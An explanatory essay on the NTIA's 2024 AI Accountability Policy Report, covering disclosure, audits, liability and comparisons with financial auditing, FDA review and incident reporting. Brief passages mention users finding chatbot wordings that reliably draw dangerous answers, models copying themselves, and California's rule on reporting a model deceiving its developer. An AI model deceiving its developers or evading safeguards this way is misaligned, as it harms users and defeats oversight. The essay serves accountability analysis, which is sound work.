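# The NTIA's 2024 AI Accountability Policy Report and the audit regimes it took as models

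## What the report says about disclosure, audits and liability

In March 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the US Department of Commerce agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, published its AI Accountability Policy Report, on how companies that build and use AI should answer for what their systems do. The report covers what companies should disclose about their systems, who should check those systems, and what should follow when a system does harm. It also draws on older fields, especially financial auditing, for arrangements that AI policy could copy.

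The NTIA does not regulate AI, so the report has no legal force. The summer before, the Center for Growth and Opportunity, a research centre at Utah State University, had pointed out in *NTIA comments on AI accountability* (2023) that the agency could persuade but could not impose binding rules.

Those comments responded to NTIA's *AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment* (2023), which asked 34 questions in April 2023 and set a deadline of 12 June. NTIA received more than 1,440 comments, and an NTIA employee read every one. NTIA's *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy* (2024) counts about 1,250 from individuals and about 175 from organisations or people writing on their behalf. Industry, including its trade associations, made up 48% of the organisational group, advocacy nonprofits 37%, and universities and other research bodies 15%.

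The report's principal author was Ellen P. Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers University. In *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report*, Goodman (2024) reports that about 47% of individual commenters objected to AI developers training their systems on copyrighted work without consent, payment or credit. She leaves that matter almost entirely to the Copyright Office and the Patent and Trademark Office, so the public's most common complaint plays very little part in the recommendations.

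The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade body, wanted an agreed definition of "accountability" before anything else. SIIA (2023) asked whether the word meant the same as "trustworthy AI" and whether it included enforcement, liability and redress. Under the definition the NTIA chose, a company is accountable if it can assure others that its systems deserve their trust and if it faces consequences when they do not. AI assurance refers to the practices used to provide that assurance, such as audits, assessments and certifications. An audit examines a system or an organisation against stated claims or criteria and ends in a reported conclusion. Independent evaluation is a broader term for any outside test or review, including red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weak points.

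### The accountability chain

Goodman describes accountability as a chain in which disclosure, documentation and access to AI systems feed into evaluations, and evaluations feed into liability, regulation and market pressure. She calls everything before those consequences an accountability input, which implies that it has no effect until somebody can act on it.

US law already forbids employers from using screening software that marks down applicants because of their race, but a rejected applicant who suspects this has difficulty proving it. NTIA's *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024) treats employment discrimination as a standard example of a wider problem, which is that people often cannot show, or even recognise, that an AI system harmed them. The Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, wrote in its comment that a plaintiff may not know whether an AI system had any part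 in the decision, let alone what data trained it or how it treated similar people. Without such facts, a plaintiff cannot make the initial showing that a discrimination suit requires.

In this chain, the employer tells the applicant that software screened her application. The vendor documents how it built the tool and on whose data. Both the applicant and the employer need this information, because a tool trained on one population may misjudge another. An outside evaluator then obtains the applications that went in and the scores that came out. Goodman notes that this "black box" access may be enough to test for discriminatory outcomes. If the evaluator finds a discriminatory pattern, the applicant has grounds to sue, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal law on job discrimination, has grounds to investigate. Other employers could also buy a different tool.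 If the vendor had advertised the tool as free of bias, the Federal Trade Commission could pursue the vendor for deception. The agency has already made companies destroy algorithms that they developed from unlawfully obtained data.

Accountability starts with disclosure, and in early 2024 developers' disclosures were inconsistent. Developers already published datasheets about training data, model cards about a single model's performance and intended uses, and system cards about several models working together. Many cited a 2019 paper by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues as their template, but the results had little in common. Meta's card for its first LLaMA language model broke the training data down by source, with 67% from one collection of web text. For Llama 2, Meta said only that it had used a new mix of publicly available data, none of it from its own products. OpenAI declined to give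 the size, architecture or training data of GPT-4. BigScience, an open research project, published a separate card for the dataset behind its BLOOMZ model. A reader who finds a gap cannot tell whether the developer hid something or did not know it. Goodman proposes standard formats in plain language, in some cases a short label like those on packaged food, with fuller versions for experts and regulators.

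Information flow includes both published documents and the information outsiders get by examining systems themselves. How much access they need depends on what they are looking for. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that tested models for dangerous abilities, argued that auditors like itself need everything a thief would have after stealing the model. Such broad access puts trade secrets and personal data at risk. It can also expose researchers to lawsuits, which is why the report is interested in safe harbours.

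### Eight recommendations and their verbs

The recommendations fall into three groups.

| Group | Subject | What the federal government should do |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance | Audits and auditors | Work with stakeholders, as appropriate, on guidelines for audits and auditors |
| Guidance | Disclosure and access | Work with stakeholders to improve standard disclosures |
| Guidance | Liability | Work with stakeholders on how existing liability rules apply to AI and whether they need additions |
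| Support | People and tools | Support and invest in infrastructure, access tools, staff and international standards |
| Support | Research | Conduct and support research on testing, on access tools and on tracing AI-generated content |
| Regulatory requirements | Audits and other independent evaluations | Require, as needed, outside evaluation and official inspection of high-risk models and systems |
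| Regulatory requirements | Capacity across sectors | Strengthen its ability to handle risks that no single agency covers, for instance with registries of high-risk systems, incidents and audits |
| Regulatory requirements | Contracting | Require suppliers, contractors and grantees to adopt sound AI governance and assurance practices |

The verbs in the report's recommendations are more informative than the headings. All three recommendations under guidance call for agencies to "work with stakeholders", which an agency can do with a few meetings and a document. Those under support mostly call for money and staff. "Require" appears twice. The recommendation on contracting uses it without a qualifier, because the government is the customer and can write its terms into the contract. Goodman hopes that habits learned on federal work will spread to the rest of the economy. The recommendation on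 audits qualifies "require" with "as needed". The remaining recommendation under "regulatory requirements", on capacity across sectors, puts no direct duty on any company.

Alan Davidson, who headed the NTIA, told reporters that the government should require independent audits of the highest-risk systems, according to Roll Call's *US agency calls for audits of AI systems to ensure accountability* (2024). The report is more guarded. It recommends that systems that pose a high risk to people's rights or safety undergo compulsory evaluation or certification "in some circumstances", for some of them both before and after release. Some agencies can already order this, and others would need new authority.

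The report does not define "high risk", though much depends on the term. Davidson said that high risk would look different from sector to sector, according to Axios' *NTIA calls for high risk AI audits* (2024). Goodman concedes that it is hard to call a system high-risk without knowing its use, and she points to a draft White House list of government uses presumed to affect rights or safety, with exemptions by context. Several commenters wanted to judge risk by a model's capability instead, so that the most powerful general-purpose systems would face scrutiny regardless of their use. Goodman keeps both criteria, so a hiring tool would qualify because of its use and a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) because of its capability.

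### What an audit should cover

Goodman starts from the narrowest kind of audit, which checks whether a system does what its maker claims. Such an audit can often end in a yes or no, and consumer protection law already punishes false claims. ForHumanity, a charity that works on AI audits, wanted auditors to stay close to yes-or-no findings in case the law makes them liable for wrong ones.

A fuller audit would go on to four other matters:

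- Risk levels: whether the company has reduced the risks enough for everyone the system affects, in the view of independent evaluators or by suitable benchmarks.
- Data quality: whether the data behind the system's design, training, testing and operation has a sound origin, fits the purpose and covers enough ground.
- Process controls: whether the company listened to workers, consumers and communities, monitors the system regularly, fixes new risks, and gives a reviewer outside the development team enough power to matter.
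- Communication: whether the documents would let an evaluator answer all these questions, whether the company has told people about the system in plain language, whether they can make sense of its outputs, and whether the company contributes to a database of incidents.

The list covers its subjects well, but it does not yet provide complete audit criteria (the agreed rules against which an auditor judges), because nearly every item depends on a word like "adequate", "sufficient" or "appropriate". If the hiring tool passes 50% of white applicants and 42% of Black applicants, an auditor can measure that gap but cannot tell from the list whether it is acceptable. The Center for Democracy & Technology recognised this difficulty in its comment, saying that a standard for a bias audit may have to set how much variation between groups is permissible, and that this is a policy judgement.

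Goodman does not expect technical standards bodies to make such judgements for the government. These bodies prefer to describe ways of measuring risk without setting the level at which it becomes unacceptable, so a company can comply with a standard and still run a dangerous system. She wants law or regulation to set those levels. She also wants more people to take part in the standards bodies' work. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) usually takes about three years to produce a standard, and buying all the ISO and engineering-institute standards that commenters cited would have cost more than $1,700.

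For now, auditors have to work without agreed rules. According to Hogan Lovells' summary, *NTIA issues report on recommended federal government actions to promote accountable AI*, the report advises them to document their work well enough for others to judge it against future standards. The summary also notes that an independent audit does not replace inspection by a regulator.

### Who should pay for harm

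The report is most tentative about liability. Goodman calls how it should operate "largely beyond the scope" of the work and mostly lists questions for others to settle. These include who along the supply chain should pay when a system does harm (the developer of the underlying model, the company that built a product on it, or the business that used the product) and whether they should pay only when they were at fault. Another is whether existing civil rights, consumer protection and contract laws are enough.

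The companies that commented tended to place responsibility on others. Anthropic, which develops models, warned that holding developers solely responsible for all potential harms could hinder progress. Salesforce, which sells customisable AI tools to other businesses, argued that its customers decide how to use a tool and are the ones who know the risk to the people affected. Both points have some merit, but if both are accepted, a rejected job applicant is left facing an employer who may understand the software no better than she does. The Future Society, a nonprofit, proposed that developers, deployers and auditors share liability, so that none of them could pass it on entirely.

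The few commenters who discussed safe harbours, which are conditional exemptions from liability, disagreed about them. Several wanted one for researchers who test AI systems in good faith. These researchers might copy protected material, collect data in breach of a website's terms, or get round technical barriers. Many still fear being sued, even though the Supreme Court narrowed the federal anti-hacking statute in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Exemptions for AI companies had less support. Senator Dick Durbin urged the government to resist any effort to exempt AI developers and users from liability for the harm they cause. The NTIA took no side and called for a thorough examination of the options, involving affected communities.

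The report left questions of liability to courts and legislatures. According to Hogan Lovells, the role of federal agencies is to collect, study and report the views of stakeholders and other agencies. That is a modest role, given that disclosures and audits get their force from the consequences that follow them.

Goodman also cites the European Union's AI Liability Directive as a pending proposal that could affect how companies handle risk outside Europe. The European Commission proposed it in 2022. It would have let courts order companies to hand over evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had led to the damaging output. These measures come close to providing what the job applicant lacks. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would drop the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and withdrew it later that year.

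### The dispute over compulsory audits

NTIA's *Requisites for AI Accountability* (2024) lists ten areas of broad support among commenters, including matching scrutiny to risk and giving evaluators better access. Commenters disagreed on whether the government should make audits compulsory.

The best argument against requiring audits was that nobody yet knew what an AI audit was. The HR Policy Association, which represents the personnel chiefs of large employers, opposed any audit requirement in hiring for the time being, arguing that mature and accepted standards for judging bias did not exist. TechNet, a technology trade group, called a mandate premature. Others objected to the cost, which the US Chamber of Commerce put at "hundreds of thousands of dollars" per audit. That sum would burden a start-up far more than a large developer. The Certification Working Group replied that audits cost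 little compared with developing the systems, which is more likely to be true of a frontier model than of a small firm's screening tool.

Commenters also raised concerns about competition, mainly in response to proposals for compulsory licensing or certification before release. Engine, an advocacy group for start-ups, predicted a "regulatory moat" around companies already in the market. OpenAI and Microsoft both supported licences for the most capable models, which lends this concern some weight. Goodman accepts that any demand for proof before release has to be weighed against ease of entry into the market.

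The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American trade unions, and several research and advocacy groups took the other side, arguing that decades of self-regulation in technology had failed. Accountable Tech, AI Now and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, among the harshest critics of industry, also had little faith in audits. They warned that rules built mainly on auditing tend to strengthen the largest companies and burden small ones, especially where a company audits itself or hires the auditor. A weak audit can also do harm by making a bad system look sound, a problem Goodman had named "audit-washing" in a 2023 article with Julia Trehu.

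The AI Accountability Policy Report supports requiring audits, but only for designated high-risk systems. The extent of the requirements should depend on the sector, the money available and the maturity of evaluation methods, so a requirement could be delayed until it can be carried out properly. The report also collects suggestions for reducing the cost. A shared board could write risk standards in modules, so that each industry need not pay for its own. Auditors could run specific queries on a system without taking possession of all the underlying data. Audits could build on companies' existing internal checks, and government or trade associations could help small firms comply.

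Goodman argues that, despite the shortage of standards and auditors, requirements give companies a reason to build better evaluation systems. Databricks, a data and AI company, wrote that the audit business was too immature to support a mandate, but a business with few customers has little reason to mature. PwC, one of the large accounting firms and a potential seller of these audits, named the absence of laws requiring them as an obstacle in itself. Goodman's argument is plausible as economics, but it does not guarantee a good audit market, since a company required to buy an audit may look for the most lenient auditor. She also calls for certified auditors and for enough expertise inside government to act as a backstop.

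The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank within the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), criticized the report's reliance on regulation on the day it was published. In ITIF's *NTIA Calls for Independent Audits of AI Systems in New Accountability Report* (2024), the center's senior policy analyst, Hodan Omaar, argued that American businesses should be hiring more AI developers, integrators and engineers, not "more auditors and lawyers", and that voluntary frameworks would adapt better to a fast-moving technology. The Center for Growth and Opportunity had made a similar case in 2023, arguing that companies already offer certifications and outside audits voluntarily to win customers.

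That works when the person at risk is the customer. A job applicant doesn't buy the screening tool or have a say in which one the employer uses. The employer chooses the tool, but an audit that found discrimination would give the applicant evidence for a lawsuit against the employer.

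## Financial auditing as the main model

American law has required listed companies to buy independent audits since the 1930s, so finance has a long record of how compulsory audits work in practice. *Financial Assurance* (2024), the part of NTIA's report that compares financial auditing with AI accountability, calls the financial system of audits an obvious reference point for AI.

A financial audit begins with a management assertion, a formal claim by a company's managers that somebody else can check. The managers of a company that sells tractors, for example, draw up the year's accounts and assert that the tractors recorded are in the warehouse, that customers owe the sums listed and that no debts are missing. The chief executive and finance chief also vouch for the company's internal controls, the procedures by which it prevents and catches its own errors. A typical control is a rule that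 whoever approves a payment cannot also send it.

The auditor, an outside accounting firm, cannot check every transaction, so it decides how large an error would have to be to matter to an investor (a "material" error) and where errors are most likely. Then it tests the company's controls, samples invoices, counts some of the inventory, and asks banks and customers to confirm balances. It then signs an opinion on whether the accounts fairly present the company's finances under the accounting standards. At larger listed companies, it also signs an attestation on whether the managers' claim about their controls is correct. The auditor provides "reasonable assurance", which is high but not absolute, and does not judge whether the business is a good one.

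### Who sets the rules, and why

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that polices the securities markets, has legal authority over the accounting rules for listed companies. It leaves most of the writing to the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), a private nonprofit, and recognises the results as "generally accepted". FASB's standards determine when the tractor company can count a sale as revenue. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) writes the standards for the auditor, such as how much evidence an opinion needs. It also registers audit firms, inspects their work and disciplines them. The PCAOB is also a nonprofit corporation, but the SEC approves its rules and budget.

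PwC told the NTIA that the financial audit system was a "child of crisis". After the crash of 1929, Congress required listed companies to publish reports and have them audited. Then in 2001 the energy trader Enron collapsed. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had also been selling it consulting. Raji, Xu and colleagues write in *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a survey of audit systems across industries, that Andersen's fear of losing a lucrative client is widely thought to have contributed to accounting that overstated profits by $1.5 billion. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the PCAOB to inspect auditors, almost seventy years after Congress had begun requiring audits. The act also made managers report on their internal controls and restricted the consulting that auditors could sell to audit clients.

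### Five ideas and what became of them

The NTIA drew five ideas from the comments on finance. Its final recommendations keep some of them and thin out the rest.

| Idea borrowed from finance | Treatment in the final recommendations |
|---|---|
| A board like the PCAOB to train auditors, assess their qualifications and rule on conflicts of interest | Support for certifying auditors, but no board |
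| A yearly assessment by listed AI companies of their controls over AI risk, documentation and disclosure, with an auditor's attestation | No yearly attestation; further thought about periodic proof of claims for deployed systems |
| Disclosure of an audit's terms and methods | Adopted: auditors should disclose their methods and their criteria for independence |
| Collaboration between companies and regulators on managing risk | Present throughout, as work with "stakeholders" |
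| A federal regulator with authority across sectors to oversee AI standards | More capacity across sectors, in existing agencies or new bodies |

The ideas that were scaled back most are those that would probably have needed an act of Congress. The report recommends that regulators have ways to recognise suitable certifications and audit methods, which resembles the SEC's arrangement with FASB. It recommends no equivalent of the PCAOB's inspectors, who go back through an auditor's files. Goodman suggests that transparency about methods and goals may be the most important check on an audit's quality.

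The yearly attestation would have applied only to listed companies, so it would not have covered OpenAI or Anthropic, neither of which was listed in 2024.

Accounting firms were keen on the model. PwC, which sells assurance, called financial reporting the "gold standard" and proposed that managers assert compliance with a standard for trustworthy AI, after which an outside firm would give assurance on the assertion. Ernst & Young and the accountants' professional institute also filed comments supporting outside verification. The idea about collaboration was supported by a quotation from SIFMA, which represents securities firms, the regulated side of that relationship. These organisations' interest is a reason to check the argument rather than dismiss it, because they know more about auditing than most of the other commenters.

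### An audit of a model

Suppose a developer asserts that its chatbot gives dangerous answers to at most 1% of questions about medicines. An auditor draws 1,000 such questions at random from last month's logs and finds 6 dangerous answers, or 0.6%, so the chatbot appears to meet the limit.

But if the true rate were exactly 1%, a sample of 1,000 would still contain six or fewer failures about 13% of the time. The auditor needs to find the highest true rate that is still plausible after seeing only six failures. If X is the number of failures in 1,000 independent questions, each failing with probability p, that rate is the p at which P(X ≤ 6) = 0.05. It is called the one-sided 95% upper bound, and here it is about 1.2%. Because this is above 1%, the auditor cannot confirm the claim, though the developer may well be right. Four failures in 1,000 would have been enough to confirm it. So would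 12 in 2,000, which is the same 0.6% failure rate as six in 1,000 but in a larger sample.

A financial auditor would have no trouble with any of this, because sampling invoices uses similar arithmetic. The difficulty is that the developer's claim is about questions people have not asked yet, perhaps in other languages or through a new product, whereas the tractor company's sales for the year form a finite list that is complete by the time the auditor arrives. If the auditor writes test questions instead of drawing them from logs, the result depends on the auditor's idea of a typical question.

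Some users also try to get dangerous answers. At a failure rate of 0.6%, a person who tries 100 separate questions has about a 45% chance of getting at least one dangerous answer, even with no special skill. Someone who finds a wording that reliably works can post it online, and last month's average failure rate is then a poor guide to next month's. Companies do falsify ledgers, but repeated requests from outsiders don't change a genuine invoice.

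The developer chose the 1% figure, and no AI equivalent of an accounting standards board has decided whether it is tolerable or what makes an answer "dangerous". Materiality in finance also takes judgement, but auditors have decades of standards and court cases to guide them.

Finally, the developer may replace the model a week after the audit. The figure of 6 in 1,000 would then describe a product that nobody uses, whereas the tractor company's accounts would still describe last year. An auditor could instead attest to the developer's controls, for instance that staff rerun the test before every release and can block a release that fails. That conclusion would still apply after an update, but it would be weaker, since a company can follow its procedure and still release a bad model if the test is poor.

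### Missing criteria and audit-washing

PwC pointed out that without generally accepted standards, the word "audit" does not convey how much work the auditor did, how much assurance the result gives or whether the auditor was qualified. By that reasoning, most AI audits in 2024 were hard to interpret because they lacked such standards.

The gap allows the audit-washing that Goodman and Trehu named, even if nobody lies. The chatbot's developer could have the auditor ask 1,000 easy questions, get no failures and truthfully advertise that result. Raji and colleagues give the real example of Clearview AI, a facial recognition company that claimed to be 100% accurate across all demographic groups under a method it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union. The company was facing legal action in several places over how it had collected images of people's faces, which an accuracy test does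 not assess.

More detailed criteria would help, up to a point. Raji and colleagues cite research in which Belgian auditors made fewer errors after their standards became more rule-based. They also cite work in which overly detailed standards encouraged box-ticking and discouraged auditors from developing the skill to handle unusual cases.

### How well the financial system works

The NTIA says the financial structure has proven "relatively effective" in providing assurance, but gives no figures. The PCAOB's inspections provide some. Each year, inspectors select audits, largely by risk, and review parts of the auditor's work. The most serious category of finding, a "Part I.A deficiency", means the auditor lacked sufficient evidence for its opinion when it signed.

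The newest results cover 780 audits by 143 firms. Jha (2026), in *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*, gives these deficiency rates:

| Audit firms | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All inspected firms | 38% | 23% |
| Big Four in the US (Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG, PwC) | 20% | 8% |
| Six US global network firms (the Big Four, BDO and Grant Thornton) | 26% | 13% |
| Other US firms with more than 100 listed clients | 52% | 18% |
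| Other US firms with 100 or fewer | 53% | 32% |
| Non-US members of global networks | 24% | 26% |
| Other non-US firms | 76% | 58% |

Rates varied widely among firms, with PwC at 9% and BDO at 34%, according to Flook's *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*. Auditors of brokerages, whom the PCAOB inspects separately, did far worse. Inspectors faulted 66% of the brokerage audits they chose in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

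A deficiency is a finding about the auditor's evidence. In its inspection report on Deloitte, which had deficiencies in 3 of 64 audits, the PCAOB (2026) cautions that a deficiency does not necessarily mean that the client's accounts are materially wrong. Similarly, the opinion of the chatbot auditor who signed off on "at most 1%" after finding 6 failures in 1,000 might be true, but the evidence did not support it. Because inspectors seek out risky audits, the 23% figure is not an estimate for audits in general.

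The trend is harder to interpret than the table suggests. The Big Four's rate rose from 12% in 2020 to 26% in 2022 and 2023, then fell, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year*. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) questions whether the drop to 8% is plausible, since it calculates that the earlier trend pointed to between 14% and 17%. It also notes that Ernst & Young went from 37% to 5% in two years. Over the same period, the SEC replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. The post suggests that the board or the SEC removed findings that inspectors had proposed, but acknowledges that this is speculation about a confidential process.

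Softer inspections across the board or better auditing might explain why the deficiency rate at the other US firms with more than 100 clients fell from 52% to 18%, but favouritism towards the biggest firms would not. Enforcement certainly slackened. Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* counts 28 completed actions over audits in 2025 before the board's chair left in July and five in the rest of the year. A deficiency rate depends on both the inspector's strictness and the auditor's care, and outsiders cannot easily separate the two.

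There is better evidence that inspections do some good. Raji and colleagues cite a study in which auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect did higher-quality work than those it could not, who mostly audited foreign companies. Another study found that inspections drove weaker auditors out of the market.

Raji and colleagues cite an average cost of $2.2 million per listed company for complying with Sarbanes-Oxley's financial reporting requirements. Congress exempted small listed companies from having an auditor attest to their internal controls. In 2017, Weili Ge, Allison Koester and Sarah McVay estimated that this exemption saved companies about $388 million in audit fees from 2007 to 2014. But some exempt companies reported sound controls when their controls were weak, and left the weaknesses unrepaired. The researchers estimated that this reduced future earnings by $719 million, and found that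 share prices were slow to reflect a further $935 million of lost value. The attestation therefore seems to have been worth more than it cost for small companies, though the estimate relies on the researchers' model of which companies were hiding weak controls.

### Who pays the auditor

Under Sarbanes-Oxley, a committee of outside directors hires the auditor, but the company under audit still pays. Raji and colleagues compared 13 audit systems, from organic food labels to nursing homes, and found that the audited party chose and paid the auditor in nine. Six of those nine count as third-party audits. All six required accreditation, but only two, financial statements and California's greenhouse gas reports, required auditors to rotate. All 13 systems gave the auditor access to private information, which outside auditors of AI have had trouble getting. Raji and colleagues argue that if the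 company also sets the scope and the result has few consequences, a third-party audit may work no differently from a company auditing itself.

The best evidence on how to pay auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which required polluting plants to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants and published it in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. About half the plants kept choosing and paying their auditors. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year these auditors earned more for accurate readings.

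Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, the fine matter in smoke. The researchers took their own measurements and found that 59% did. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely pass a plant. The plants then cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, presumably because the regulator now had accurate readings and could punish violators.

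Raji and colleagues cite the trial as evidence on the effect of who pays the auditor. But the trial changed how auditors were assigned, paid and checked at the same time, so it cannot show how much the change in payment alone contributed. An engineer in the trial could also return to the same chimney and repeat the measurement against a legal limit, an advantage that AI auditors lack.

Other findings support this. Drivers who can choose where to have their emissions tested tend to choose lenient garages. In a study of nearly 17,000 supplier audits, inspectors were more lenient at sites they had visited before. The evidence for rotating auditors to prevent such familiarity is mixed, because a departing auditor takes away years of knowledge about the client. Raji and colleagues conclude that AI needs an oversight board, modeled on the PCAOB, with the power to set independence rules and discipline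 auditors. They published that recommendation two years before the NTIA's report, which did not recommend such a board.

### Scarce auditors and their liability

Goodman sees a dilemma in setting independence rules for AI auditors. Strict rules shrink the already small pool of people who could audit advanced AI, while looser rules would bring in more auditors but might make their audits less valuable. Anthropic told the NTIA that the talent is in private labs. The European Union met the same problem with its Digital Services Act, which requires yearly independent audits of the largest online platforms. The Mozilla Foundation warned that few organisations were ready to do these audits and that many likely candidates had ties to the industry.

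The Gujarat experiment suggests that the dilemma is partly avoidable. Paying auditors from a common fund does not shrink the pool of auditors the way a rule against past business with the client does. One commenter, Data & Society, proposed other sources of funding for AI audits.

Goodman hopes that certification programmes will increase the supply of auditors, but concedes that overly strict ones could shrink it. The research collected by Raji and colleagues supports training over licensing. Several studies found that changing the licensing requirements for accountants made no meaningful difference to their quality. Food inspectors looking at identical conditions disagreed 60% of the time on how to apply the health code. In a randomised trial, they became more accurate and consistent after training and peer review.

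Financial auditors also face lawsuits. ForHumanity, the AI audit charity, wanted certified AI auditors to be liable for "false assurance of compliance". Goodman leaves open whether auditors should be accountable only to their clients or also to the public. American courts have been wary of the broader duty. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court held that a lender who had relied on carelessly audited accounts could not recover damages for negligence, since auditors would otherwise owe money to an unlimited number of strangers. Congress, however, lets investors in newly issued shares sue the auditor that certified misleading accounts. No such statute covers a job applicant whom an audited screening tool wrongly rejects, and the applicant has probably never seen the audit.

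The Future Society objected that placing all the liability on auditors would assume that they can detect novel risks. The lack of criteria is also a problem, because a court needs a standard of competent work to tell a careless audit from an unlucky one. If the chatbot's auditor certified a failure rate of "at most 1%" based on 6 failures in 1,000, a statistician could easily show the mistake, but it would be very hard to disprove an opinion that the developer's safeguards were "adequate".

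## Medicines, cybersecurity, sustainability reports and product labels as models

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American regulator of medicines and medical devices, checks many products before they go on sale, whereas an accountant checks a company's books after the year is over. Various people had called for "an FDA for AI" since 2017, and several commenters proposed versions of the idea to the NTIA.

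### Device classes and premarket review

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Class I covers simple things such as elastic bandages, and makers can sell most of them without any review. For most Class II devices, which include powered wheelchairs and much of the software that reads medical scans, the maker files a premarket notification, or 510(k). The maker has to show that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, usually without a clinical trial. Most Class III devices, such as implanted pacemakers, need premarket approval. The maker has to show that the device itself is safe and effective, normally with results from patients.

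According to NTIA's *Food and Drug Regulation* (2024), notification could be a useful model for limited-risk AI systems because a regulator would see them before release. But it could also slow or discourage development.

Another drawback, besides delay, is that small differences can add up, because a notification compares each device with an earlier one. In 2010 DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, recalled a metal hip implant that the FDA had cleared this way without a clinical trial. Brent Ardaugh, Stephen Graves and Rita Redberg later traced its line of "equivalent" devices back more than fifty years. AI developers release new models far more often than manufacturers release new hip implants. If reviewers accepted each model as equivalent even though it failed 5% more often than the one before, ten releases could raise the failure rate by 63%.

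Premarket approval avoids this problem but needs something definite to test. The maker of software that flags collapsed lungs on chest scans states an intended use, and reviewers can count how many collapsed lungs the software catches and how many healthy patients it flags by mistake. In drug trials, FDA staff and the manufacturer agree in advance on such a measure, called an end point. A general-purpose chatbot has no single intended use. The same model may draft contracts, write code and answer questions about medicines, and no end point covers all of these tasks.

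For this reason, the AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) favours FDA-style review of finished applications over review of the models underneath them. The institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, had convened specialists in drug regulation and AI. It took no position on whether the United States needs a new agency. For the underlying models, it wanted at least compulsory documentation and thought financial regulators' treatment of systemic risk might be a better guide.

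That may concede too much, because a regulator can test for a few specific dangers without a list of every use. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed to the Senate in 2023 that before release, models should have to pass tests for dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves. However, such tests would cover only half of what the FDA does. Since 1962, after the drug thalidomide had caused severe birth defects, drug makers have also had to prove that their products work, and the agency weighs benefits against risks. AI Now argues that AI policy has neglected this half, and that red-teaming does not supply it because red-teamers look only for weaknesses.

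The institute also notes that AI systems, unlike drugs, keep changing. Congress dealt with part of this problem for medical devices in a 2022 law, which lets a maker get advance approval for a plan for how its software may change and how it will test each change. The scan-reading company can then retrain its software and measure it against the same end point. A chatbot developer could adopt the procedure, but would still have to choose the end point.

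The best argument for review before sale is that it gives the regulator power over companies. A drug company cannot market its product until the FDA agrees, so it has a strong reason to cooperate, and AI Now finds that the agency's influence drops sharply once a product is on the market. Fines are a weaker incentive because large technology companies can budget for them. The institute also says the approval requirement produced knowledge, because companies had to study how their drugs worked in order to sell them. On that view, review would cause delay, as the NTIA feared, but companies would use some of that time to produce information that nobody now has. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, who oppose licensing AI, predict stagnation instead. AI Now itself accepts that the FDA's hurdles have reduced competition and that the agency's reliance on industry fees gives companies leverage over it.

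### Incident reports

The FDA also collects reports of harm after sale. Device makers must report deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions, generally within 30 days, while doctors and patients can report voluntarily. The agency receives more than two million device reports a year and publishes most of them. A report does not prove that the device caused the injury, and no one can calculate a failure rate from the reports alone because they do not include how often people used the device safely.

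The NTIA called this database exemplary and compared it with the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which takes reports from pilots and other aviation workers. Device makers report because the law requires it, whereas pilots report voluntarily and in confidence, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report within ten days. Goodman recognised that an AI database would need either mandates or incentives to attract reports. She wanted it to include incidents that harmed nobody, as aviation's does.

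The NTIA worried about over-reporting. If a chatbot answers ten million questions a day about medicines and gives dangerous answers to 0.6% of them, it could generate 60,000 reports a day, most of them about answers nobody acted on.

Legislators have since made some AI incident reports compulsory, mostly with high thresholds:

| Rule | Who reports | What they report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
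| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Developers | Serious incidents | Without undue delay |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers | Deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law | 15 days at most, and less for the gravest cases |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | Catastrophic harm, injuries from stolen models or loss of control, and some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
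| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Large frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours |
| Federal order on automated vehicles | Manufacturers and operators | Certain crashes | Five days for the most serious |

The EU's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025. Those for high-risk systems were due a year later, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring. California's law took effect in January 2026. Its definition of what developers must report keeps the number of reports manageable but leaves out most everyday harm. If a biased screening tool rejects a job applicant, the developer does not have to report it in California, while in Europe the case could count as a breach of equality law.

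### Broken promises and ordered audits

The United States has no general federal law on privacy or cybersecurity. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has partly regulated both through its power to stop unfair and deceptive business practices. In 2001 the drug company Eli Lilly sent an email with all 669 addresses visible to people who had signed up for reminders about the antidepressant Prozac, although it had promised them privacy. The FTC argued that this promise implied reasonable precautions and was deceptive because Lilly had not taken them.

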